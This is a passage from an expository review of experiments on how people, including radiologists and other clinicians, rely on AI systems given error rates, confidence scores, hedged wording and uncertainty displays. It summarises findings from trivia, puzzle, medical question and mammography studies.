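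People can also judge a system without an accuracy label. In an experiment by Carragher and Hancock (2023), cited by Kokje and colleagues, participants relied more on a good face-matching system than on a poor one, whether or not they were told its accuracy. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people generate diagrams with an AI system whose error rate was 10%, 30% or 50%. Those who saw more errors used it less. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. In both experiments, participants could see at least some of the mistakes, whereas a patient using a diagnostic app usually cannot.

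### Telling users about a system's limitations

A developer can also describe how a system fails. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, a preregistered study, meaning that they published their hypotheses before collecting data. In the study, 418 UK adults each rated 15 predictions from an AI system that judges whether a skin lesion is melanoma. Every screen showed a melanoma score, a score for how closely the image resembled the system's training data, and a map of the pixels that influenced the result.

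The groups differed only in their introduction. One saw no example predictions, and others saw confident predictions, unconfident predictions or one of each. The last group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could greatly change the system's output.

Disclosing this weakness did not lower trust. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who had learned about it rated their trust in single predictions at 0.73 on average, against 0.67 for people who had seen no examples. They also thought the system was more accurate (0.75 against 0.69). Perhaps admitting a fault makes a developer seem more honest. But people who saw the same mix of examples without being told about the limitation averaged 0.71 and did not differ significantly from either group, so the examples may explain much of the difference. On a general questionnaire about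 trust in the system, the effect disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how trusting people had been beforehand.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered far more than the introduction. Participants judged five different sets of 15 cases, and the sets explained about 31% of the variation in how far trust in single predictions lay from the system's measured performance. The introductions explained about another 3%. Part of that gap probably arises because the system performed better on some sets than on others, so the distance between trust and performance would vary between sets even if everyone gave the same rating. The sets explained only 6.4% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introductions another 5.4%. Trust also came no closer to the system's performance as people worked through the 15 cases, which is unsurprising if nobody told them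 which predictions were right.

The participants only rated predictions and never had to accept or reject one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured what people did with AI advice. It argues that trust ratings do not show whether people take good advice and refuse bad advice. An average of 0.73 could come from someone who trusts every prediction equally or someone who can tell good predictions from bad ones.

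### Which outputs to doubt

Simply splitting the overall figure by output would have helped the students in the tissue experiment. In the version with false positives, the system gave 40 positive results, ten of them wrong, and 20 negative results, all correct. Its precision was 75% and its false omission rate was zero. The figure "20% wrong" gave the students the same reason to doubt all 60 recommendations. If they had been told that a quarter of the positives were wrong and none of the negatives were, they would have known which 20 they could safely accept.

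The split matters much more when a condition is rare, because precision can then be far below overall accuracy, as it is for the hospital's tumour system. These experiments cannot show how people would cope with such a gap, because about half the tissue samples were positive and about half the face pairs matched.

A description of where the system fails would have helped users even more. Telling them that it is always wrong when just over half the cells are light would have cut the number of recommendations they had to doubt from 40 to ten. Real faults are seldom so easy to describe, and a developer who knew of one like this would presumably fix it. Users also have to be able to recognise the cases described. Someone who learns that a slight blur can change a melanoma score still cannot tell whether it changed theirs. The developer could have the system attach a confidence score to each output,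 but users would then need to know how to use that number.

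## What people do with a confidence score on each case

With a confidence score on each output, a user could accept high-confidence answers and check the rest. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) ran an early test of this idea in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. People accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions were no better. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) attributed this to users also struggling with the cases on which the AI had low confidence.

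Suppose a system gives 90% confidence for half of its answers and 50% for the other half, and is right at those rates. A user who accepts every answer will be right 70% of the time. A user who accepts only the 90% answers and decides the other cases alone will also be right 70% of the time if they get half of those cases right. If they get 80% of them right, their overall accuracy rises to 85%. A perfectly calibrated score therefore helps only a user who does better than the system where its confidence is low.

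Gor and colleagues reduced this overlap in their trivia tournaments by using questions that exploited different weaknesses in people and AI. Teams of experienced players answered 43% of the bonus questions correctly before they saw their two AI teammates' suggestions and 82% afterwards. They would have scored 78% by always picking the better of the two AI answers. When players revised an answer, they followed agreement between the AIs in 55% of decisions and a confidence score in only 2%.

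### Probabilities on two kinds of puzzle

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* includes two further experiments that compare probabilities with other kinds of help. In the first, 100 students tried ten visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. One group had no AI. The other four saw an AI system's answers, which were right for six of the ten puzzles. Of those four, one saw only the answers, and the others also saw either a language model's written explanation, a heatmap of the important parts of the image, or the probability of each option.

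Students without AI got 24.6% of the puzzles right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The differences among those four groups were not significant. The group with probabilities did best, at 60.5%, but a student who copied every AI answer would have scored 60%.

In the second experiment, 80 students answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was again right on six. Here is how students with probabilities compared with those who read a language model's explanation:

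| Task and type of help | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Visual puzzles, explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57% |
| Logic questions, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Logic questions, explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the visual puzzles, probabilities seem to have helped students catch errors. But each group had only 20 students and four wrong answers, and the differences in error correction fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The probabilities and the explanations also came from different AI models, so the two groups may not have faced equally tempting mistakes.

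The students could probably have made better use of the probabilities. After the experiment, the researchers tried a simple rule on the same responses, accepting the AI's answer when its two highest probabilities were far apart and otherwise keeping the student's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule has not been tested on new students or puzzles, so the true gain could be smaller.

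On the logic questions, students shown probabilities did slightly worse than students who saw only the AI's answer (48.5%), while those shown explanations did much better than either group. One likely reason is that the language model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so students had no warning of the errors. On the visual puzzles, the probabilities were more evenly spread across the options. A written argument is also easier to check against a written question than against a grid of shapes. The task, the model and the quality of the probabilities all changed between the two experiments, so we can't tell from the results which mattered most.

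Explanations are not a safe replacement for confidence scores. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions.

### Learning to read a miscalibrated score

People who use a system repeatedly may learn how reliable its confidence scores are. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 online participants, who each completed 50 trials. In each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw which colour an AI system had judged the most numerous and how confident it was, to the nearest 10%. They guessed whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether they were correct.

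The number of dots of each colour was actually equal, so participants could only go by the confidence score. The AI was right half the time. Each participant saw one of four kinds of score:

| Kind of score | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Correct guesses, first 10 trials | Correct guesses, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
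| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten. They accepted 92% of its right answers in those last ten trials, so they had learned to tell right answers from wrong ones rather than just becoming more suspicious.

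People had much more trouble with the reversed score, on which high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% of people still guessed correctly on at most 60% of the last 20 trials. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15% did that badly.

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model based on log-odds. The log-odds of a probability c are log(c / (1 − c)), which is 0 for 50%, about 2.2 for 90% and about −2.2 for 10%. If the AI states confidence c, the model gives the user's belief v that the answer is right as

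log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the user's baseline trust, which raises or lowers belief in every answer, and w is their sensitivity to the score. A user with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the score at face value, one with w = 0 ignores it, and one with a negative w treats high confidence as a bad sign.

Participants started with an average b of 0.60 and w of 0.69. They therefore trusted a 50% answer too much, believing it had about a 65% chance of being right, and treated differences between scores as smaller than they were. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8. These averages imply roughly the following beliefs, next to the accuracy implied by the way the researchers generated the scores:

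| Stated confidence | Belief at the start | Belief after 50 trials | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 13% | under 1% |
| 60% | 71% | 32% | 1% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 26% |
| 80% | 83% | 88% | 95% |
| 90% | 89% | 99% | over 99% |

The participants had learned most of the pattern but still trusted the 70% answers far too much.

In the model, the user compares the outcome of each trial (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with their belief v, then adjusts b (baseline trust) and w (the weight they give the scores) by a fraction of the difference. The change in w is also multiplied by the log-odds of the stated confidence, so w doesn't change after a 50% score. Suppose a new user sees an answer with 90% confidence, believes it has an 89% chance of being right, and learns it is wrong. With the average learning rates for the overconfident AI, their belief in the next 90% answer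 falls to 82%. Their belief in a 50% answer also falls, from 65% to 55%, because most of the adjustment is to baseline trust.

The model also suggests how some people failed to learn the reversed score. People who learned it ended with an average w of −2.15. Those who didn't ended with a w of almost exactly zero, so they had stopped using the score without discovering that they could read it in reverse. Their sensitivity to the score hardly changed after the AI made a mistake.

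These results probably overstate how quickly people would learn with a real system. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. The best score that Poelitz and colleagues obtained from a language model in a puzzle task had an AUROC of only 0.65. If a system is right about half the time at 60% confidence and two thirds of the time at 80%, a user will need many more cases to notice the difference in accuracy.

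### Users who never find out

The participants improved because they found out after every trial whether the AI was right. A patient who photographs a mole, or a parent who asks a chatbot about a rash, may not find out for months, if at all. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is delayed or missing. Without any feedback, the best guess is that people will keep their initial beliefs and accept many of an overconfident system's mistakes.

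The developer should therefore correct the score before users see it. One correction serves every user, whereas each participant in the experiment needed dozens of trials to learn to make it themselves. Even people who do get feedback, such as programmers who run the code a chatbot suggests, would benefit. Someone who has learned to discount an overconfident system's scores may discount them too much after an update fixes the problem, so the developer should tell regular users when the meaning of a score changes.

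Feedback can also make the score less important. According to Poelitz and colleagues, a 2022 experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin found that stated confidence affected whether people believed an answer, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it. The trivia players had many chances to see how accurate their two AI teammates were. When the teammates disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27% of the time early in the tournaments and 75% by the end, though changes in topic between rounds may account for some of the improvement.

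### Hedges in ordinary sentences

Most chatbot answers come without a confidence score, and a fluent answer can make people more confident whether or not it is right. In one experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, people answering difficult questions about films rated their confidence at an average of 30 without AI and 76 when they could ask for AI advice, even though the advice was nearly always wrong.

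*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a language model's answers with the model's own. People's confidence was less well calibrated and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Both gaps narrowed for all three models tested when the researchers applied a selection rule to results from an experiment they had already run, so that the style of explanation matched the model's confidence. The study measured how confident people felt, so it doesn't show whether they would have made better decisions.

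In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) measured decisions by asking 404 people in the US eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight, and everyone could search the web. For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For others, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

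| What participants saw | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 63.9% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 72.8% |
| No AI | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly improved accuracy compared with unhedged answers. The improvement from impersonal hedges was not significant, but the two kinds of hedge also did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence that saying "I" matters is weak.

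The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge carried no information about whether an answer was wrong. The hedges seem to have worked by getting people to check. In the group with first-person hedges, participants said they had done their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. When the AI was wrong, they reached the right answer 52% of the time if its answer was hedged and 44% if it was not. People who never saw a hedge did so 33% of the time, which suggests that hedging some answers made people more careful with the others too. When the AI was right, a hedge lowered accuracy only slightly, from 92% to 89%.

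People without AI still did best, at least numerically. Nearly all of them searched the web, whereas people with unhedged AI answers seldom did. The AI was wrong half the time, so anything that made people ignore it was likely to help. With a system that is right 95% of the time, random hedges could easily waste more time than they save. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, which is a drawback for the developer.

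### Hedges on the right answers and the wrong ones

Poelitz and colleagues tested what happens when hedges do carry information. In their task, a person describes a puzzle piece and an AI system tries to pick it from 24 similar ones, but the person can't see the AI's board. They showed 210 people recordings of these games and asked whether they would accept the AI's latest move. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time.

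| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the AI's board | 65% | 30% |

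With only the original message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped a lot, even without any statement of confidence, because people could compare the piece with the one they had asked for. A chatbot can do something similar by quoting the passage its answer relies on.

Placing hedges only on wrong moves helped further, but a developer could not do this without already knowing which moves were wrong. The realistic version added a hedge whenever the model's own uncertainty was high. It flagged 42 moves, of which 29 (69%) were wrong. Since 64% of all moves were wrong, it was hardly better than random at picking out wrong moves. The hedges lowered acceptance of flagged wrong moves from 57% to 41%, but they lowered acceptance of flagged right moves more, from 87% to 49%.

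The acceptance rates imply that people judged about 56% of moves correctly with the description alone, 54% with the model's hedges and 67% with the ideal ones. Rejecting every move would have been right 64% of the time. Differences between the model's hedges and the description alone were not significant, so the experiment does not prove that realistic hedges do harm, but it gives no reason to add them.

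Before adding hedges, a developer can compare the error rate among hedged answers with the error rate among all answers. If the two are close, the hedge is only a general warning, because hedged answers are about as likely to be wrong as answers overall.

### One score or many

A long answer may contain several claims, some much more doubtful than others. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of showing uncertainty in such answers. Their 192 participants, mostly graduates, answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model that was right on four. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and the last saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

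More detail did not make people more accurate. The group without uncertainty information got 65.7% of the questions right, and the other groups got between 61.7% and 64.8%, with no significant differences. The displays did change how people behaved:

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 67% | 56% | 34% |
| Score for each reasoning step | 67% | 32% | 25% |
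| Highlighted words | 73% | no significant change | no significant change |

People who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the highlighting reassured people, perhaps because most of the text had none. The highlighting was based on the model's probability for each word, so a false statement in predictable language could look safe.

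People seem to have used the diagram of reasoning steps in place of outside checking. They clicked fewer links, did fewer searches, and were less confident in their own answers, but they did not agree with the AI more often. A single score for the whole answer also lowered their confidence, without significantly changing how often they checked or agreed with the AI.

These results look hard to reconcile with those of Kim and colleagues, who also used eight medical questions, an AI that was right half the time and participants who could search the web. Putting the main comparisons together makes the differences clearer:

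| Signal | Link between the signal and errors | Could people check? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges (Kim and colleagues) | None, placed at random | Yes | Accuracy rose from 64% to 73% |
| One score per answer (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Model's own estimate, uncalibrated | Yes | No significant change in accuracy |
| Ideal hedges (Poelitz and colleagues) | Only on wrong moves | No | Fewer wrong moves accepted |
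| Hedges from the model's uncertainty (Poelitz and colleagues) | Very weak | No | No significant improvement |

Uninformative hedges helped in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues but not in the puzzle, probably because people could check the medical answers. Someone who doubts a medical answer can search for a better one, but someone who doubts a puzzle move they can't see can only accept or reject it, so a misplaced hedge leads them to reject good moves along with bad ones.

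The two medical experiments may have had different results because participants in the 2026 experiment were already checking more often. Without uncertainty information, they reported searching the web for about half of the questions, compared with about a fifth in the earlier experiment. The two papers calculate these averages differently, but the gap is large. A prompt to check can't have much effect on people who already check, and many of the 2026 participants said they knew language models make things up. The form of the signal could also matter, since a hedge at the start of a sentence is harder to overlook than a bar beside the text.

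Neither medical experiment used a calibrated signal, so they cannot show how much one would help. A useful next experiment would give people the same medical answers with random hedges, calibrated scores or no signal, and let only half of them search the web. If calibrated scores helped the people who couldn't search, the benefit would have to come from the information in the score, because those people couldn't act on a reminder to check.

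## What doctors do with AI error information

Most participants in the experiments on confidence scores were new to the task and had little to add when the AI system was unsure. Doctors are likely to do better, because someone who has read thousands of scans can check the system's output against the image. Medicine also has the best evidence on how experts use such systems, including an experiment with over 200 radiologists and a trial with about 55,000 women.

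### Probabilities beside a chest X-ray

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked with the X-ray alone, with AI predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The AI gave the probability that the patient had each of several chest problems. The main results cover two of these, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities in the middle of the chest, including the heart.

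Before starting, the radiologists also saw the system's performance statistics, a comparison with other radiologists, and 50 example X-rays with its output. For each patient, they estimated the probability of each problem and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. Most of these problems have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average opinion of five chest specialists as the truth.

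The AI system separated positive from negative cases better than 78% of the radiologists did, with an AUROC of 0.85. When radiologists saw its probabilities, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the system's but became no more accurate on average. The clinical history, which the AI system did not use, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

The average effect was zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Seeing the AI's probability helped when it was below 20% and did harm when it was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that there was no problem.

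### Two mistakes in combining evidence

Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of how radiologists combine the AI's evidence with their own. In terms of odds, it is

final odds = (radiologist's own odds)^d × (likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction)^b

If the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own assessment were independent, a radiologist who weighed both correctly would multiply their own odds by the AI's full likelihood ratio. That corresponds to b = 1, where b is the weight on the AI's prediction, and d = 1, where d is the weight on the radiologist's own assessment. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.87 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight.

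For example, suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of disease (odds of 1:4), and the AI's prediction should multiply those odds by ten. The correct probability is then 71% (odds of 10:4), but a radiologist with the estimated weights would say only 35%.

The second mistake radiologists make is to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both come from the same X-ray. If the radiologist and the AI system are both responding to the same shadow, the prediction adds little, and the estimated chance of disease should stay near 20%.

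Overlap can even reverse the direction in which a prediction should move the radiologist's estimate. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and the AI gives one patient a 40% chance of it. Taken alone, that is evidence of disease. But suppose the radiologist has seen a large shadow and put the chance at 70%. Suppose also that of every 100 patients with such a shadow, 70 have the disease, and the AI gives a 40% score to 15 of those 70 and to 15 of the other 30. Then half of the patients with such a shadow and a 40% score have the disease, so the radiologist should lower the estimate to 50%. A radiologist who assumed independence and used the estimated weights would raise it to 77%.

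The radiologists' answers showed the same pattern. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their estimates on average, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. Giving the AI too little weight could not have caused this, because their estimates would still have fallen, only by less than they should have.

The researchers also used the model to sort assessments by whether seeing the AI's probability should help:

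| What the model predicts | Share of assessments | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| The AI helps | 25% | 11 points lower |
| The AI may help or harm | 54% | 3 points higher |
| The AI harms | 22% | 4 points higher |

These changes cancel out almost exactly when weighted by their shares. The model probably describes what went wrong fairly well, although the researchers had not registered it in advance and the AI system dates from 2019.

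Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI system alone or to a radiologist without AI. The AI alone did better than radiologists using it when it gave a probability below 20%, and radiologists did better than the AI when it was uncertain. Software could also combine the AI's estimate with the radiologist's. In their data, a statistical combination had an AUROC of 0.88, better than 86% of the radiologists. Nobody has tested whether radiologists would still report their honest estimates if they knew software would adjust them.

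### Scans that only the AI flagged

ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in Stockholm, used AI software alongside two radiologists to read mammograms from 54,991 women. Radiologists then discussed each flagged scan and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the first two columns of figures below, and the third is their product.

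| Who flagged the scan | Flagged scans that led to a recall | Recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 100 flagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28.2 |

The radiologists recalled women much less often when only the AI had flagged the scan than when only a colleague had. But the women recalled on the AI's flag alone were over six times as likely to have cancer as those recalled on a colleague's alone, so the radiologists seem to have wrongly dismissed many of the AI's flags.

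But the 22% is the precision among recalled cases, and precision among all cases flagged only by the AI could be far lower. The radiologists reviewed those scans and recalled the most suspicious 4.6%, finding one cancer for every 100 scans flagged. The number of cancers among the other 95 women was not yet known because the trial had not finished following them. If the radiologists had recalled 14.2% of these scans and found no more cancers, precision would have fallen from 22% to about 7%.

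The rows for scans with two flags are better evidence that the radiologists undervalued the AI. The radiologists recalled 57% of the women flagged by both radiologists but only 39% of those flagged by the AI and one radiologist, even though the second group yielded nearly seven times as many cancers per flagged scan. The first group could have matched that rate only if about one in five of its dismissed scans had shown cancer, which is very unlikely because only 2.5% of the women recalled from that group had cancer.

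The researchers note that low recall does not necessarily mean mistrust, because the AI may flag signs that are harder for a radiologist to see. The type of cancer also matters. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that, for invasive cancers alone, precision was 13% for recalls prompted only by the AI and 3.07% for those prompted by one radiologist. This suggests that roughly four in ten cancers found through AI-only recalls had not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with one in ten for a single radiologist.

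The trial did not test whether displaying precision would have changed the decisions. The figures for scans with two flags would have given the radiologists a good reason to take the AI more seriously. For scans flagged only by the AI, it is unclear which figure to display. The 22% would encourage more recalls, but it reflects which women the radiologists chose to recall and would probably fall as they recalled more. The true precision among all such scans might be close to 1%, which could discourage recalls. Displaying the chance of cancer for each AI score would be more useful than either figure.

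A French experiment found similar scepticism. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists check first reads made by AI software or by another radiologist. All four had received a summary of the software's performance and common failures. They corrected an error in 19.1% of readings when they knew the first reader was an AI, and in 13.6% when they did not know.

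The radiologists were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong AI read as a wrong human one. But they dismissed 13 correct AI findings of cancer and, judging by the paper's totals, no correct human ones. Accuracy was still lower when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), mainly because the software raised more false alarms. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the software. All four radiologists had the performance summary, so the experiment cannot show what difference it made.

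### Performance statistics for a sore throat

Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, varied what clinicians saw. The participants were 121 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients remotely. Each diagnosed four patients using the Centor score, a standard checklist of symptoms, and then four others using an AI prediction based on a photograph of the throat.

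The first group saw the AI's sensitivity, specificity, precision and negative predictive value, next to the same figures for a rapid strep test. The second saw which features of the throat had influenced the prediction, and the third saw photographs of similar and contrasting cases. The AI was a mock-up, and the researchers chose its predictions and statistics.

| What clinicians saw | Infected patients identified | Uninfected patients identified | Uninfected patients sent for a test |
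|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 10% | 75% | 30% |
| AI and performance statistics | 62% | 77% | 45% |
| AI and important features | 60% | 65% | 51% |
| AI and comparison cases | 62% | 90% | 40% |

The group shown statistics did not differ significantly from either of the other AI groups. Clinicians shown comparison cases were better at recognising uninfected patients than those shown important features, and that was the only significant difference in accuracy among the three displays.

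The improvement over the checklist is less impressive than it looks, because the checklist showed a likelihood of strep throat of only 11–17% for infected patients, and a clinician who believed it would have answered "negative" every time. Clinicians who saw the statistics also trusted the AI less than the checklist, said they understood it less, and sent more uninfected patients for a test.

The AI's predictions were always right, so accepting all of them would have given a perfect score. Clinicians who saw the statistics agreed with 69% of the predictions. Because there were no wrong predictions, the experiment cannot show whether the statistics would help doctors catch errors. It also had no group that saw the predictions without statistics, so it cannot show whether four statistics are better than none.

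### How a yes-or-no answer moves a radiologist

A Swedish experiment with 758 old mammograms suggests that the threshold behind an AI system's yes-or-no answer can influence a doctor who never sees that threshold. Half the mammograms came from women with cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. Three radiologists read them in the usual way, with two readers per scan and a discussion of any scan that either reader had flagged. They first read the scans without AI and then, after a six-week gap, with an AI system's yes-or-no answers, scores and marks on the image.

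| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, years earlier | 61% | 98% |
| Experiment without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Experiment with AI | 75% | 86% |

Nobody had told the radiologists how many of the women had cancer. The researchers think the radiologists gradually noticed that cancer was common in this set and became quicker to flag a scan. The AI system's threshold came from ordinary screening, and its answers partly reversed this shift. The radiologists changed 168 of their initial reads from positive to negative and only six from negative to positive.

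With AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed, so they missed 23 more overall. They also raised 71 fewer false alarms, about three for each additional missed cancer. Few hospitals would accept that trade. In a population where 1% of women have cancer, the same shift in sensitivity and specificity would avoid about 300 false alarms for each additional missed cancer, which some hospitals might accept. A hospital that changes its AI system's threshold may therefore change its radiologists' threshold too.

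The base rate alone can also affect how carefully people search. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), says that people miss more cases as the condition becomes rarer. But he adds that if AI removed half of all screening scans, the base rate among the rest would rise only from about 0.4% to 0.8%. Bernstein and colleagues assumed in their mammography simulation that radiologists would catch many more cancers after AI had removed the low-risk scans. Radiologists' vigilance when half their scans show cancer is weak evidence for that assumption, because cancer would still be rare in the remaining scans.

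### When the AI misses a cancer

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wrong AI advice more directly. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The software marked suspicious areas and gave each a score out of 100. The researchers chose a set with unusually many AI errors, including 14 cancers the software had missed and 14 healthy scans it had wrongly marked.

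For cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also seemed to search these scans slightly less, with an eye tracker recording 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. In practice, the software would miss a much smaller share of cancers than in the study, so overall sensitivity would fall far less. But when it did miss one, the radiologist might be the only remaining safeguard.

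The healthy scans that the software wrongly marked had the opposite result, with readers' specificity rising from 21% to 39%, so the false marks did not lead them to recall more healthy women. One reason may be that readers took the low scores on some marks as reassurance, though the researchers counted those marks as errors. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal scan on which the software marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area on it without AI, and only two did with AI.

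In an earlier experiment, five radiologists read chest X-rays with AI results that showed only "Normal" or "Abnormal". When the result was wrongly "Abnormal", they recommended a follow-up scan for up to 86% of healthy patients, compared with 51% without AI. When it was wrongly "Normal", they missed up to 33% of cancers, compared with 3% without AI. The number of cases was small, but the radiologists made these mistakes even though they knew that the system's AUROC, an overall measure of performance, was above 0.85.

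Reporting a low false omission rate might not prevent them either. If only one in 900 of a system's all-clears is wrong, a busy radiologist has a sensible reason to look less carefully after one. The share of cancers that the system misses, say 10%, shows more clearly what the radiologist still has to find. None of these experiments compared the two figures.

Taib and colleagues advise developers to choose thresholds that reduce misses, since readers seem able to dismiss false marks. According to AuntMinnie, they also say this should not increase the number of marks, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds for scans with no marks to 34 seconds for scans with four or more. A radiologist's knowledge of a system can also go out of date. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser's editorial warning that experienced readers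 used to a good system may overlook changes in its performance after a software update.

### What doctors ask to see

*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, Piehl and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts. It found that AUROC, which papers on medical AI often report, was not enough. Some participants wanted sensitivity, specificity and the threshold, and others wanted the numbers of false positives and false negatives. Many also wanted to know whose data the developer had used, so they could judge whether their patient resembled the patients in that data.

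*Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 11 physicians in Belgium, who wanted evidence of accuracy, error rates, false positives, negative predictive value and reproducibility. One radiologist objected to software that always gives an answer: "The software will never say that it doesn't know." The physicians thought AI would be most valuable in ambiguous cases, but they also trusted it least in those cases. The chest X-ray experiment suggests they were right to be wary, since uncertain predictions were the ones that made radiologists less accurate.

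These interviews covered too few doctors to show what most want. Doctors may also misread the figures they request, as most physicians did in the textbook problems about medical tests. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from a European society for medical imaging informatics, says that radiologists are often left to interpret such metrics without adequate guidance. The interviews suggest that doctors may want to know about both kinds of error and whether the figures apply to their patients. Counts from the hospital's own patients would meet both needs.

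### What expertise protects against

Expertise helps most when a doctor can see why the AI system is wrong. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five of seven radiologists disagreed with the AI on 86 occasions and were right on 76. A single radiologist would be less reliable than such a majority. The kind of finding also matters. The radiologists in Sossavi and colleagues' experiment rejected 63% of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about harmless masses. In the Swedish experiment, radiologists were less likely to abandon a correct positive read when a scan showed several signs of cancer or one that was easy to recognise.

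Experienced readers did badly when the AI gave an all-clear, which leaves a doctor nothing specific to check. More experience does not seem to protect doctors from wrong advice in general, either. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists' accuracy rose by three percentage points with correct AI advice and fell by seven with wrong advice. The overall benefit of AI did not differ significantly between early-career and established dermatologists.

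Doctors also can't easily learn a system's weaknesses on the job. Physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* struggled to learn from patient outcomes that contradicted an AI system's suggestions. The participants who watched coloured dots did learn, but they had a confidence score and a clear answer in every trial.

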